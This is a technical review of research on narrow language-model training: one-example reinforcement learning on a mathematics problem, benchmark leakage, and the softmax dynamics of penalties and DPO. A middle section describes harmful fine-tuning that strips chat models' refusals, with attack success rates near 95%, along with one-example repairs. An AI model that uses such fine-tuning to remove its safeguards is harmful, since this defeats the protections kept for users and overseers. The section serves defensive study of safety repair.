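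Training on a fixed target answer would push the model towards the same text at every repetition. In RLVR, the model writes new text each time. Its input at each token includes everything it has written so far, so a thousand attempts at one problem amount to a thousand different training texts. These contain steps, such as substituting values into a formula, that also occur in solutions to other problems. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so anything that appears equally often in right and wrong attempts, such as a mention of the objects in the problem, has almost no net effect on the update. Training instead reinforces whatever distinguishes the right attempts from the wrong ones. The wrong attempts serve as the unrewarded comparison, as silence did in Jenkins and Harrison's experiment with pigeons.

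### One problem against 1,209

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, applied this method mainly to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Alibaba's 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. To choose a problem, they first trained the model on 1,209 problems for 500 steps and ranked the problems by how much the model's success rate on each varied during training. The top-ranked problem gives the wind pressure on a sail at one speed and asks what speed would produce another pressure. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, but the stored answer is 12.8, so the reward at first favoured the less accurate answer. The model could already solve the problem before training, when 57.8% of its attempts ended in 12.7 and 6.3% in 12.8.

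Each step used 128 copies of the problem with eight attempts at each, or 1,024 attempts. After 1,540 steps (about 1.6 million attempts), the model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, had risen from 36.0% to 72.8%, and its average over six mathematics tests from 17.6% to 35.0%. Training on a geometry problem for 2,000 steps gave slightly higher scores, 73.6% and 35.7%. Training on all 1,209 problems gave 73.6% and 35.9%.

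The gains reached every branch of mathematics in MATH500 (scores in %):

| Branch | Before training | One algebra problem (the sail) | One geometry problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 37.1 | 88.7 | 89.5 | 91.9 |
| Counting and probability | 31.6 | 63.2 | 65.8 | 68.4 |
| Geometry | 39.0 | 56.1 | 63.4 | 58.5 |
| Intermediate algebra | 43.3 | 62.9 | 55.7 | 57.7 |
| Number theory | 24.2 | 79.0 | 83.9 | 85.5 |
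| Prealgebra | 36.6 | 81.7 | 81.7 | 79.3 |
| Precalculus | 33.9 | 64.3 | 66.1 | 67.9 |

The topic of the training problem hardly predicted where the gains fell. Training on the geometry problem gave the best geometry score, but it beat the sail problem by only three of the 41 geometry problems in MATH500. Training on a number theory problem raised the number theory score to 66.1%, while training on a precalculus problem raised it to 82.3%. For each run, Wang and colleagues took these figures from the training step with the best MATH500 score, which slightly inflates the results for all the trained models. Outside mathematics the gains were small. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that mostly have four options, training on the sail problem raised the score from 30.2% to 32.2%.

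The model's success rate on the sail problem approached 100% within 100 steps, but its average score across the six tests rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. Wang and colleagues had added a term to the loss that favours varied output, so the model still made occasional mistakes. If it were right 99% of the time, about 10 of the 128 groups in a step would still contain a mistake and provide a training signal. By step 1,860, its solutions to the sail problem mixed correct working with gibberish in several languages, but its answers to test problems stayed readable and its MATH500 score was 74%.

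### How much of the gain is answer format

The scoring program looked for a final answer inside a box command, but at the start of training only 60% of the model's MATH500 responses contained a boxed answer. Up to about 40% of responses ended in repetition. To see how much of the gain came from fixing these faults, Wang and colleagues ran the training again with a reward for any answer the program could read, right or wrong.

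| Training | MATH500 | Minerva Math | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 8.1 | 17.6 |
| Sail problem, any readable answer | 65.4 | 22.1 | 29.2 |
| Sail problem, matching answer | 72.8 | 29.8 | 35.0 |
| 1,209 problems, any readable answer | 65.0 | 17.6 | 28.7 |
| 1,209 problems, matching answer | 73.6 | 32.4 | 35.9 |

The format reward alone produced 80% of the MATH500 gain with one problem and 77% with 1,209. On the six-test average, it produced 67% and 61% of the gain. This makes it much less surprising that training on one problem worked nearly as well as training on 1,209, since a model can learn to finish and box an answer from almost any problem. Most of the other problems tried individually also raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points.

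The word "format" may understate what training changed. Wang and colleagues had a second language model look for a correct answer anywhere in each response, boxed or not. It gave scores of 35.8% before training and 74.6% at step 1,860, almost the same as the program's. The untrained model therefore often failed to reach a correct answer at all, rather than writing it in the wrong place, and training made it reach one more often.

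The remaining gain depended on the problem and its stored answer. Training on the cube root alone gave a score of 65.4%, no better than with the format reward, so the remaining gain seems to require a problem with several steps. Correcting the stored answer from 12.8 to 12.7 made little difference. Changing it to 4, which the model could learn to give, lowered the score to 57.0%. Changing it to an absurdly large number, which the model never produced and so was never rewarded for, gave 64.4%.

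Prompting achieved much of the same effect without any training. Adding the sail problem and a solution written by the model itself to the prompt raised the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after training on the problem. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including this one, and found that most had understated the untrained models' scores. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when tested properly. The gain from training also depends on the starting model. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model already scored 73.4% on MATH500, and training on the sail problem raised that only to 74.6%.

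### Leaked tests and random rewards

Some of the test problems may have been in the pretraining data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Such overlap could also explain the strange results in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), where random rewards raised the MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, one-example training by 24.4 and correct rewards by 28.8 (as quoted by Chandak and colleagues). Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that only correct rewards gave a steady improvement on freshly generated arithmetic.

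But leakage cannot fully explain the one-example results. The same model could complete only 0.4% of the problems in Minerva Math, a set of university science and mathematics problems, yet training on the sail problem raised the smaller model's score there from 8.1% to 29.8%. Training with the format reward produced about two-thirds of that gain.

### Where one example fails

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a variant of GRPO to train two models on one problem at a time, for 300 steps in batches of 128. Training on a mathematics problem selected by the same ranking method raised Qwen2.5-7B from 40.8% to 65.2% on MATH500, compared with 71.0% for a full training set. Randomly chosen problems gave 58.7% and 63.0%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 32.5% to 30.3%, although the full set raised it to 38.6%. On SynLogic, a collection of 35 types of logic puzzle, training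 on one puzzle left both models below 1%, while full training brought Qwen to 42.6% and Llama to 21.0%.

They conclude that one-example training works only where the model is already strong, which they measure by how often at least one of many attempts succeeds. Leakage was not necessary for improvement. Neither model could complete the text of any puzzle in a set about newly defined arithmetic operations, yet one-example training raised Qwen's score on that set from 27.2% to 69.2%. But random rewards also raised that score to 53.6%, so much of the gain did not depend on learning to solve the training puzzle.

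Training on SynLogic may have failed because Qwen had never solved the selected puzzle and so started with no signal. Wu, Wang and colleagues therefore tried two easier puzzles, which Qwen solved in 5 and 1 of 16 attempts. The model soon solved them reliably and also improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on other types. The generalisation gradient was therefore steep across puzzle types, whereas it was nearly flat across branches of mathematics. A plausible reason is that the branches share a way of writing solutions that was common in Qwen's pretraining data, and the puzzle types do not.

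Learners built for a single task can also generalise narrowly. *Acquiring Human-Like Data-Efficient Mechanics Prediction from Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system for predicting physical motion that generalised poorly from one observation. Switching among a few similar observations considerably widened the range over which it generalised.

### One-example training in 2026

*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) reports an independent test of the model that Wang and colleagues released. The scores were close to theirs, at 32.8% before training and 72.6% after. The test confirms the scores of one trained model, but it did not repeat the training.

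In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on one problem for 140 steps and tested it on subjects from physics to sociology. Each step used 128 copies of the problem and 16 attempts at each copy, for a total of about 287,000 attempts. Training on one prealgebra problem raised the average score across subjects from 6.4% to 29.2%, compared with 25.0% after training on 1,389 selected mathematics problems and 19.5% after training on the full MATH training set. In biology, training on the single problem raised the score from 5.1% to 51.7%.

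Those starting scores are suspiciously low. Random guessing on a ten-option test such as MMLU-Pro, one of the tests used, would score about 10%, so the untrained model was probably failing to give readable answers. Putting the prealgebra problem in the prompt, with no training, raised biology to 40.3%. One geometry problem raised biology to 55.1% but lowered the mathematics score from 20.4% to 15.5%, a pattern that a transfer of mathematical reasoning would be unlikely to produce.

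The best training problem was artificial and asked how many photons of a given wavelength would break all the hydrogen bonds in a piece of DNA. The stored answer is 2, but it should be 3, because two photons supply only about 598.5 of the 600 kilojoules per mole required, using the problem's own figures. Training on it worked well despite the slightly wrong answer, as it did with the sail problem.

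The reward does not have to depend on the correct answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on six problems, for 100 rounds each with eight attempts per round. The reward favoured answers in which the model was already confident, and for these six problems such answers were mostly wrong. Two unseen test problems nevertheless went from wrong to right. This is a small sample, but it shows that making a model more decisive through training can improve its answer to one problem even as it reinforces a mistake on another.

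### Teaching or eliciting

Researchers dispute whether RLVR teaches a model new skills or elicits existing ones, making the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. A common test is to compare pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, before and after RLVR. If RLVR only elicits existing skills, the original model should catch up with the trained one when k is large, and several groups have found that it does. But pass@k can overstate the original model's ability, because faulty reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer by luck.

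In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a large set of problems rather than one. Its score on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the untrained model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's top choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and raised the untrained model's score to 18.4%. Only forcing the untrained model to begin with the word "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%.

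The untrained model could evidently do most of the work once it was steered at a few key points. The steering still mattered, because the score was only 14.7% when the untrained model's own first choice was used at those points. Whether making better choices there counts as a new skill depends partly on how "skill" is defined.

Gradients help explain why training on one problem can affect how a model solves many others. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, sampled 1,000 attempts from a small Qwen model at each of 100 problems per difficulty group and compared the gradients of the correct attempts. Easy problems, which the model solved at least 10% of the time, had very similar gradients. By the first-order rule, a training step on one of them should therefore help with the others. Some hard problems had gradients unlike those of any other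 problem, and the model did not improve on them even when it found correct answers. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reported a similar sharing effect in a small artificial world, where success on any of several rules strengthened one mechanism that then applied to all of them.

Studies of the weights also support elicitation, but more weakly. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) finds that a single direction of change in each weight matrix accounts for most of the improvement. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the weights move in nearly straight lines and takes this as support for elicitation. But a straight path shows only that training kept pushing the weights in one direction, not that the untrained model could already solve the problems.

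There is strong evidence that one-example training elicits skills the model already has. About four-fifths of the MATH500 gain from the sail problem required only a reward for readable answers. The last fifth required a suitable problem and a roughly correct answer, but the model could learn little mathematics from a problem it could already solve. That part of the gain more likely came from choosing and completing familiar steps more reliably. The rise from 1.5% to 42.6% on logic puzzles in *Mirage or Method?* is a better candidate for new skill, but it required a full training set.

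## Restoring refusals with one example

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning easily weakens this behaviour. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmful requests with compliant answers is enough, and even harmless data can do it. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tried to restore the refusals with a single training example. As with the mathematics problems, the model already had the skill before the narrow training began, but here the signal was one fixed target answer, repeated ten times instead of more than a million.

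### One request and one refusal

Zhang and colleagues first damaged several models by fine-tuning them on 100 harmful requests with answers. They then fine-tuned each damaged model on a single example, which paired a question about how to bypass system security checks with a short refusal ending in an instruction to follow security guidelines. Training lasted ten epochs, so each model saw the example ten times. This took one or two minutes on Llama 2 7B.

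They measured the harmful-response rate, the share of harmful requests a model answers, on 330 requests not in the training data. Many papers call this the attack success rate.

| Model | Before damage (%) | After damage (%) | After repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 0.0 |

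The repair of GPT-4.1 used ten examples instead of one because OpenAI's fine-tuning interface does not accept fewer. Damaging the three open models with 1,000 harmful examples hardly changed the result. After repair, their rates were 0.0%, 17.0% and 10.6%. The repair also worked when the damaging data contained the same question about security checks with a harmful answer.

All three open models answered fewer harmful requests after the repair than before the damage. The wording of the refusals changed too. In one published sample, the original Llama model refused a dangerous request and explained the danger. The repaired model gave a shorter refusal that ended by asking the user to follow safety guidelines, much like the training example. At least part of the new behaviour therefore came from copying that example.

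### How the example was chosen

The candidates were 256 harmful requests from 11 categories, with refusals written by Llama 2 7B. Zhang and colleagues chose among them by two-level optimisation. The inner level trains the damaged model on the selected example, and the outer level scores the repaired model and adjusts the selection. The score to be minimised is

D(original, repaired) on harmful requests + D(damaged, repaired) on ordinary tasks + λ‖w‖²

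D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities and grows as they differ. The first term favours an example that restores the model's original responses to harmful requests, and the second favours one that preserves any useful skill the fine-tuning taught. The selection w is a list of 256 zeros and ones, with a single 1 when only one example is allowed. The last term is then the same for every candidate, so it matters only if the search temporarily allows fractional weights.

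It is unclear how much this search helped, because Zhang and colleagues did not test randomly drawn examples. The nearest comparison started with a Llama 2 7B model that answered 95.2% of harmful requests and repaired it separately with one example from each of 11 categories. Every example lowered this rate, to 7.4% on average. A refusal about illegal activity lowered it to 0.6%, one about financial advice to 15.2% and one about malware to 16.4%. Three refusals of more general requests, including the one about security checks, lowered it to 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.3%. Most of the repair therefore did not depend on careful selection, though a refusal tied to one topic sometimes generalised less well. Using more refusals improved safety little further and lowered the models' scores on a database task.

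The example may not have to be a refusal. The same search, run on a dataset of human preferences published by Anthropic, picked an exchange in which a user asks to hear something bad and the assistant replies that it does not understand. Training on this exchange lowered the harmful-response rate to 0.0% for both Llama models and 19.6% for Mistral. A model that only learned to avoid answering would score as well as one that learned to recognise harm.

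### Harmless requests and other side effects

Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether one-example repair makes a model refuse harmless requests more often, which is called over-refusal. They did test ordinary tasks, and the scores barely changed. Llama 3.1 8B scored 98.3% on writing database queries and 84.9% on school mathematics before and after the repair, so the repaired model does not refuse everything. But over-refusal mainly affects harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and a mathematics test contains few of those.

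A model can have a low harmful-response rate and still refuse too many safe prompts. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that refused every harmful prompt in one test, while its refusals of safe prompts in another rose from 2.8% to 15.6%. For this reason, *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), a software library for measuring and repairing such damage, separately scores refusals of prompts that sound alarming but are harmless.

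An independent test of the repair gave much weaker results. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method on models they had damaged with three datasets of different sizes. The table converts their safety rates into harmful-response rates.

| Damaging data | Llama 3.1 8B, before and after repair (%) | Qwen3.5 9B, before and after repair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 examples | 82 → 0 | 97 → 64 |
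| 500 examples | 90 → 33 | 95 → 47 |
| 1,000 examples | 89 → 87 | 98 → 98 |

The table shows that one example is not always enough, contrary to Zhang and colleagues' claim that the repair works however many harmful examples caused the damage. It does not show that dataset size caused the failures, because the datasets also differed in content. On a Llama model fine-tuned only on harmless database queries, the repair also lowered accuracy on that task from 81% to 19%. For the other five combinations of model and harmless task, accuracy changed by about one percentage point. Poor tuning may explain some of the bad results, since Li and colleagues had less reason to tune a rival method than their own. But a repair that depends on careful tuning is less useful to a company that must repair many customers' models.

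Their own method trains a patch on 5,000 harmful requests, each paired with the same refusal, and on ordinary tasks. When they left out the ordinary tasks, the model repeated the same few tokens, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 68.3% to 24.7%, roughly the level of guessing. The ordinary tasks kept the change from spreading, as the car text did in the four-feature model. One-example repair has no such safeguard, and probably avoids the same collapse because it stops after ten repetitions.

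### A few shared directions

Zhang and colleagues attribute the restoration of hundreds of refusals by a single example to the training gradients for different refusals lying in a few shared directions. They examined these gradients with singular value decomposition (SVD).

A model's weights are arranged in matrices (tables of numbers), and the gradient for each matrix is a table of the same size. SVD rewrites such a table, G, as a sum of simple patterns:

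G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern is a column of numbers, u, multiplied by a row, v, so all its rows are scaled copies of each other. The singular value σ measures the pattern's strength, and the patterns are listed from strongest to weakest. If a table has two patterns with strengths 3 and 1, the first accounts for 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, of the sum of the table's squared entries. A table has approximately low rank if a few patterns reproduce it almost completely.

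The top 20 patterns in the refusal gradients accounted for 86% (Llama 2) to 95% (Qwen) of the sum of squares, although a matrix of this size can have thousands of patterns. The directions for one general refusal overlapped with those for the average of the whole candidate set by 0.75 to 0.94, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the gradients for two refusals also point the same way along these directions, the first-order rule predicts that a training step on one will strengthen the other.

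Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing the damaged model's weights along only the top 20 patterns, which was enough to restore refusals. With this variant of the method, Llama 2 still answered many harmful requests when they multiplied the change by less than about 0.8, and it refused many harmless ones when they multiplied it by more than 1.2.

The low rank alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because each token in an example adds at most one pattern to the gradient of a weight matrix, so any short example has a gradient of fairly low rank, whatever its subject. A comparison with other tasks is more informative. A follow-up paper, *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), reports that the gradients for ordinary tasks spread over many more directions. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals with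 science questions using the Fisher matrix, which combines the gradients of many examples. On average, the strongest direction accounted for 49% of the measured total for refusals and 27% for science questions. Some of this difference may come from the wording, since refusals tend to be worded more alike than answers to science questions.

Zhang and colleagues also derived a limit on the number of training steps needed to bring the loss close to its minimum:

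steps ≤ constant × r × (ℓ/μ) × log(starting gap / final gap)

The gap is how far the loss is above its minimum, r is roughly the number of directions in which the loss curves strongly, ℓ limits how sharply it curves, and μ sets how steep the slope must remain away from the minimum. The number of parameters does not appear, which fits the paper's finding that Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all converged within ten epochs. However, the result assumes that r is small and concerns only the loss on the training example, so it can explain why a model learns one refusal quickly, but not why the model then refuses other requests.

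### Are refusals and harmful answers opposites?

Zhang and colleagues add that the main refusal directions are nearly opposite to the gradients of the damaging data, so that a refusal cancels the damage. They do not report the angle, and related measurements do not fit this claim well. *AsFT (2025)* compares the weight changes from harmful fine-tuning with those from the original safety training and finds that they are mostly at right angles. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, compared the weight changes from harmful, useful and refusal training in five models. Their measure of overlap ignores sign, so exactly opposite changes would count as identical, yet harmful and refusal training were never the most similar pair and were sometimes the least similar. The strongest directions of safety training also amplified the effects of mathematics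 and harmful training, so they do not seem to be specific to safety.

Both comparisons concern the total weight change from long training, not the gradient in a damaged model, so they do not directly refute the claim. Guo and colleagues came closer by ranking harmless examples by how similar their gradients were to those of harmful data. Training on the 100 least similar examples still raised one Llama model's harmful-response rate from 0% to 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for 100 random examples. Gradient direction affected the amount of damage, but the damage did not require a close match with harmful data.

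A repair only has to make the model more likely to refuse than to answer. It could do so by changing the weights in a different direction, leaving most of the weight change that caused the damage in place.

### Switched off or erased

Guo and colleagues studied models damaged by harmless data, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They first trained the models on either 256 or 10,000 extra refusal examples, which lowered the harmful-response rates to 0%. They then fine-tuned the models on 100 ordinary instructions for five epochs. The rate rose to 85.7% for the Llama model trained on 256 extra refusals and to 59.6% for the one trained on 10,000.

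Ten refusal examples were enough to bring the rate back to 0%, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary instructions. Guo and colleagues report five epochs of repair training, so the model saw each refusal five times. They did not test repair with only one example or measure over-refusal. After the 50-example repair, most scores on ordinary tests changed little, but in two of eight runs accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions fell by 10.6 and 13.0 points.

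They conclude that fine-tuning had switched refusals off, not erased them. In their account, the damaged model still detects harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal. In one test supporting this, they made each reply begin with an apology such as "I'm sorry", without further training. The harmful-response rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other. However, refusals usually follow apologies in ordinary text, so a model could refuse after an apology without detecting any harm. Trying the same opening on harmless requests would have helped to separate these explanations.

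Guo and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the model, which converts each layer's representation into scores for possible next words. In the damaged model, refusal words' scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but compliant words' scores rose earlier and higher. The rise in refusal words' scores is better evidence that some of the old behaviour survived. In another test, they replaced the damaged model's final-layer representation with the undamaged model's, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words. That result was almost guaranteed, since the model computes the scores for its first word directly from this representation.

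Training seems able to suppress harmful answers as well as refusals. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or answers. Seth and colleagues cite work in which light fine-tuning brought back hazardous behaviour that unlearning had apparently removed. In both cases, recovery after so little training suggests that much of the machinery needed for the behaviour was still present.

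But quick recovery does not show how much of that machinery was specific to refusing. Language models learn short, repetitive answers easily, and the repaired Llama model's borrowed wording suggests that some of its refusals were new. A useful control would be to take a model that had never learned to refuse and train it on the same one or ten examples. If refusals spread just as widely in that model, the fast repair would be weak evidence that the damaged models had kept their old refusals. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues report such a control.

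## What happens when an answer is penalised

The repairs in the previous section trained the model to imitate a refusal. A penalty only makes a given answer less likely, so the answer that replaces it depends largely on which others were already likely. Penalties also have no natural stopping point. Ordinary training lowers the loss −log p(y) of a target answer y, which cannot fall below zero. The simplest penalty, gradient ascent, raises this loss for the penalised answer, and the loss can grow without limit as p(y) approaches zero.

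### The arithmetic of one penalty

Suppose a model chooses among a few answers and training can move each answer's score z freely. Under softmax,

log p(y) = z(y) − log Σ exp(z(j)), summed over all answers j

If y's own score rises, log p(y) rises at the rate 1 − p(y). If another answer's score rises, log p(y) falls at the rate p(i). A penalty on y moves every score against these slopes:

Δz(y) = −η(1 − p(y)) and Δz(i) = +η p(i) for every other answer i

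Rewarding an answer reverses both signs in the formula, but the resulting changes in the probabilities are not the reverse of those from a penalty. The table starts from probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01 and uses a large value, η = 5, to make the effect of one step easy to see.

| Answer | Start | Fourth penalised | Fourth rewarded | First penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.971 | 0.014 | 0.183 |
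| Second | 0.20 | 0.023 | 0.047 | 0.638 |
| Third | 0.09 | 0.006 | 0.037 | 0.166 |
| Fourth | 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.903 | 0.012 |

Penalising the fourth answer changes the four scores by +3.5, +1, +0.45 and −4.95. The favourite's probability rises by 0.27, although the fourth answer's probability was only 0.01 before the penalty. Nearly all of the gain comes from the second and third answers, which lose probability because their scores rise by much less than the favourite's.

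The large step exaggerates this effect but does not cause it. For a small step, the change in log p(i) for any answer other than y is about

η (p(i) + p(y) − S), where S is the sum of all the squared probabilities

Here S is 0.538. When the penalty falls on the fourth answer, only the first answer has p(i) + 0.01 above 0.538, so only the first gains probability. When the penalty falls on the first answer, p(y) alone exceeds S, so all the others gain. S never exceeds the largest probability, so a small penalty on the model's most probable answer never lowers the probability of any other answer.

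Repetition widens the difference between the effects of rewards and penalties. The factor 1 − p(y) shrinks as a rewarded answer becomes more likely, from 0.99 to 0.10 after one step in this example, so further rewards have less effect. For a penalised answer, the same factor grows towards 1, so further penalties stay close to full strength. A second penalty on the fourth answer would raise the probability of the most likely answer to 0.9997.

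### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this concentration of probability the squeezing effect. They proved that, for a softmax classifier with fixed features, penalising an answer always lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely alternative. If that alternative already holds most of the probability, the probabilities of all other answers fall. The effect is stronger when the penalised answer was already unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced their toy examples without a neural network, which supports the view that softmax itself causes the effect.

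They then looked for it in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of training on preferences. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, DPO minimises

−log σ(β[g(y⁺) − g(y⁻)])

where g(y) is the log of the answer's current probability divided by its probability before training, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and β is a constant. Only the gap between the two answers matters, so the loss can fall while both become less likely.

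Ren and Sutherland trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 such pairs and tracked the probability of various answers to 500 of the training prompts. In the eight-epoch run they describe most fully, the preferred answers, the rejected answers and rephrasings of both all became less likely. The lost probability went to the most likely token at each position. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63, a faster rise than ordinary fine-tuning produced for its target answers. These tokens do not necessarily form a good answer, which Ren and Sutherland suggest is why models sometimes repeat phrases after long preference training.

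The rejected answers in such datasets usually come from people or other models, so the model being trained assigns them low probability. If that causes the squeezing, raising that probability before DPO should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland therefore fine-tuned one model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, and the squeezing weakened. The extra training on rejected answers made the model slightly worse before DPO, but after four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its answers to those of a normally trained model in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did in 60%.

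A penalty on one prompt also changes the answers to other prompts through the gradient kernel. In the simplest case, the scores for a prompt x′ change by a fixed fraction of the changes for the trained prompt x. Suppose the fraction is one half and the four answers are equally likely for x′. Penalising the fourth answer to x, as in the table, then moves the probabilities for x′ from 0.25 each to 0.66, 0.19, 0.14 and 0.01. The most likely answer to x has become the most likely answer to x′, although training did not include x′ or reward that answer.

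The DPO experiments do not test this directly, since all the tracked prompts came from the training set. The evidence for positive signals is better. When Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models on target answers, the models became more likely to answer one training question with the answer to another, which may explain some hallucinations.

### When the preferred answer falls too

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement", and they produced it by training on a single prompt. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree in one word. After one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning towards the preferred words, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. They did this separately for ten prompts. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability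 of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the words that gained were harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

Softmax alone cannot explain why a preferred answer becomes less likely during training. When two one-word answers to the same prompt are compared, raising the preferred word and lowering the rejected one have equal and opposite side effects on all the other words, so these effects cancel. If the scores could move freely, the preferred word's probability would have to rise.

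The scores of different words cannot change independently. A language model computes each word's score as the dot product of its representation of the prompt and the word's own vector. DPO moves the representation in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose the vectors are (1, 1) for "No", (2, 0) for "Never" and (−1, 1) for "Yes", where the first number stands for negation. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is (−1, 1). Adding this to the representation changes the score of "No" by 0, "Never" by −2 and "Yes" by +2. The model learns to prefer "No" to "Never", as intended, but it does so by moving away from negation, which also raises the score of "Yes".

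The same thing happened with refusals. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B chat models write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, then used DPO to train the models to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. After training, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on unseen prompts. The training aimed only at refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness doesn't explain the drop.

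A score computed from the model's representations predicted which pairs would cause the damage. It adds up the representations at every token of each answer, takes the dot product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. Higher scores meant larger falls in the probability of the preferred answers, while a count of the differences in wording predicted little. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length, raised refusal rates instead of lowering them.

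Penalties can also suppress correct answers in reinforcement learning. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) finds that under GRPO, the algorithm used for training on one mathematics problem, the likelihood of some correct answers barely rises or even falls.

### Training on penalties alone

Despite these results, a model trained only on penalties can improve, as Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems, with eight attempts at a problem each time it came up. One version only rewarded correct attempts, and another only penalised wrong ones. The table gives scores on the MATH test set for one attempt (pass@1) and for the best of 256 (pass@256).

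| Training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |
| Penalties, with rewards at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 |

Training on penalties alone produced almost all of the gain in single-attempt accuracy and, unlike training on rewards, did not reduce the number of problems the model could solve in many attempts. The model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability, stayed close to the original level with penalties alone but fell quickly with rewards alone. Qwen3-4B can answer with or without a long stretch of reasoning first. Penalties raised its score without long reasoning to 94.0%, compared with 94.5% for the same model with long reasoning. Rewards alone did not improve the score without long reasoning.

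Both are Qwen models with strong mathematical skills. A penalty for every wrong attempt also penalises answers that the scoring program cannot read, so some of the gain may be the improvement in format that Wang and colleagues found with one problem. Zhu and colleagues conclude that penalties refine what the model already knows.

### Likely and unlikely mistakes

The main difference between these experiments is where the penalised answers came from. Zhu and colleagues penalised answers that the model had just written, which tend to be ones it gives high probability. In the four-answer example, this is closer to penalising the first answer, which raises the probability of all the others, than to penalising the fourth. This helps only if the right answer is already among those others, as it usually was for a model that could solve 96.9% of the problems in 256 attempts. The penalties also stop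 once the model stops making mistakes, whereas gradient ascent on a fixed answer continues after the model has stopped giving it.

With enough attempts, penalties and rewards have the same average effect. Suppose only the second of the four answers is right, and training penalises each wrong answer as often as the model gives it. The scores then change on average by −0.14η, +0.16η, −0.018η and −0.002η. Rewarding the right answer as often as the model gives it produces the same four changes. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses the general form of this identity. Differences in practice probably arise because eight attempts cover very few of the possible solutions. A reward makes the correct solution that the model happened to write more likely and the other correct solutions less likely, while a penalty on a wrong solution lets all the correct ones become more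 likely.

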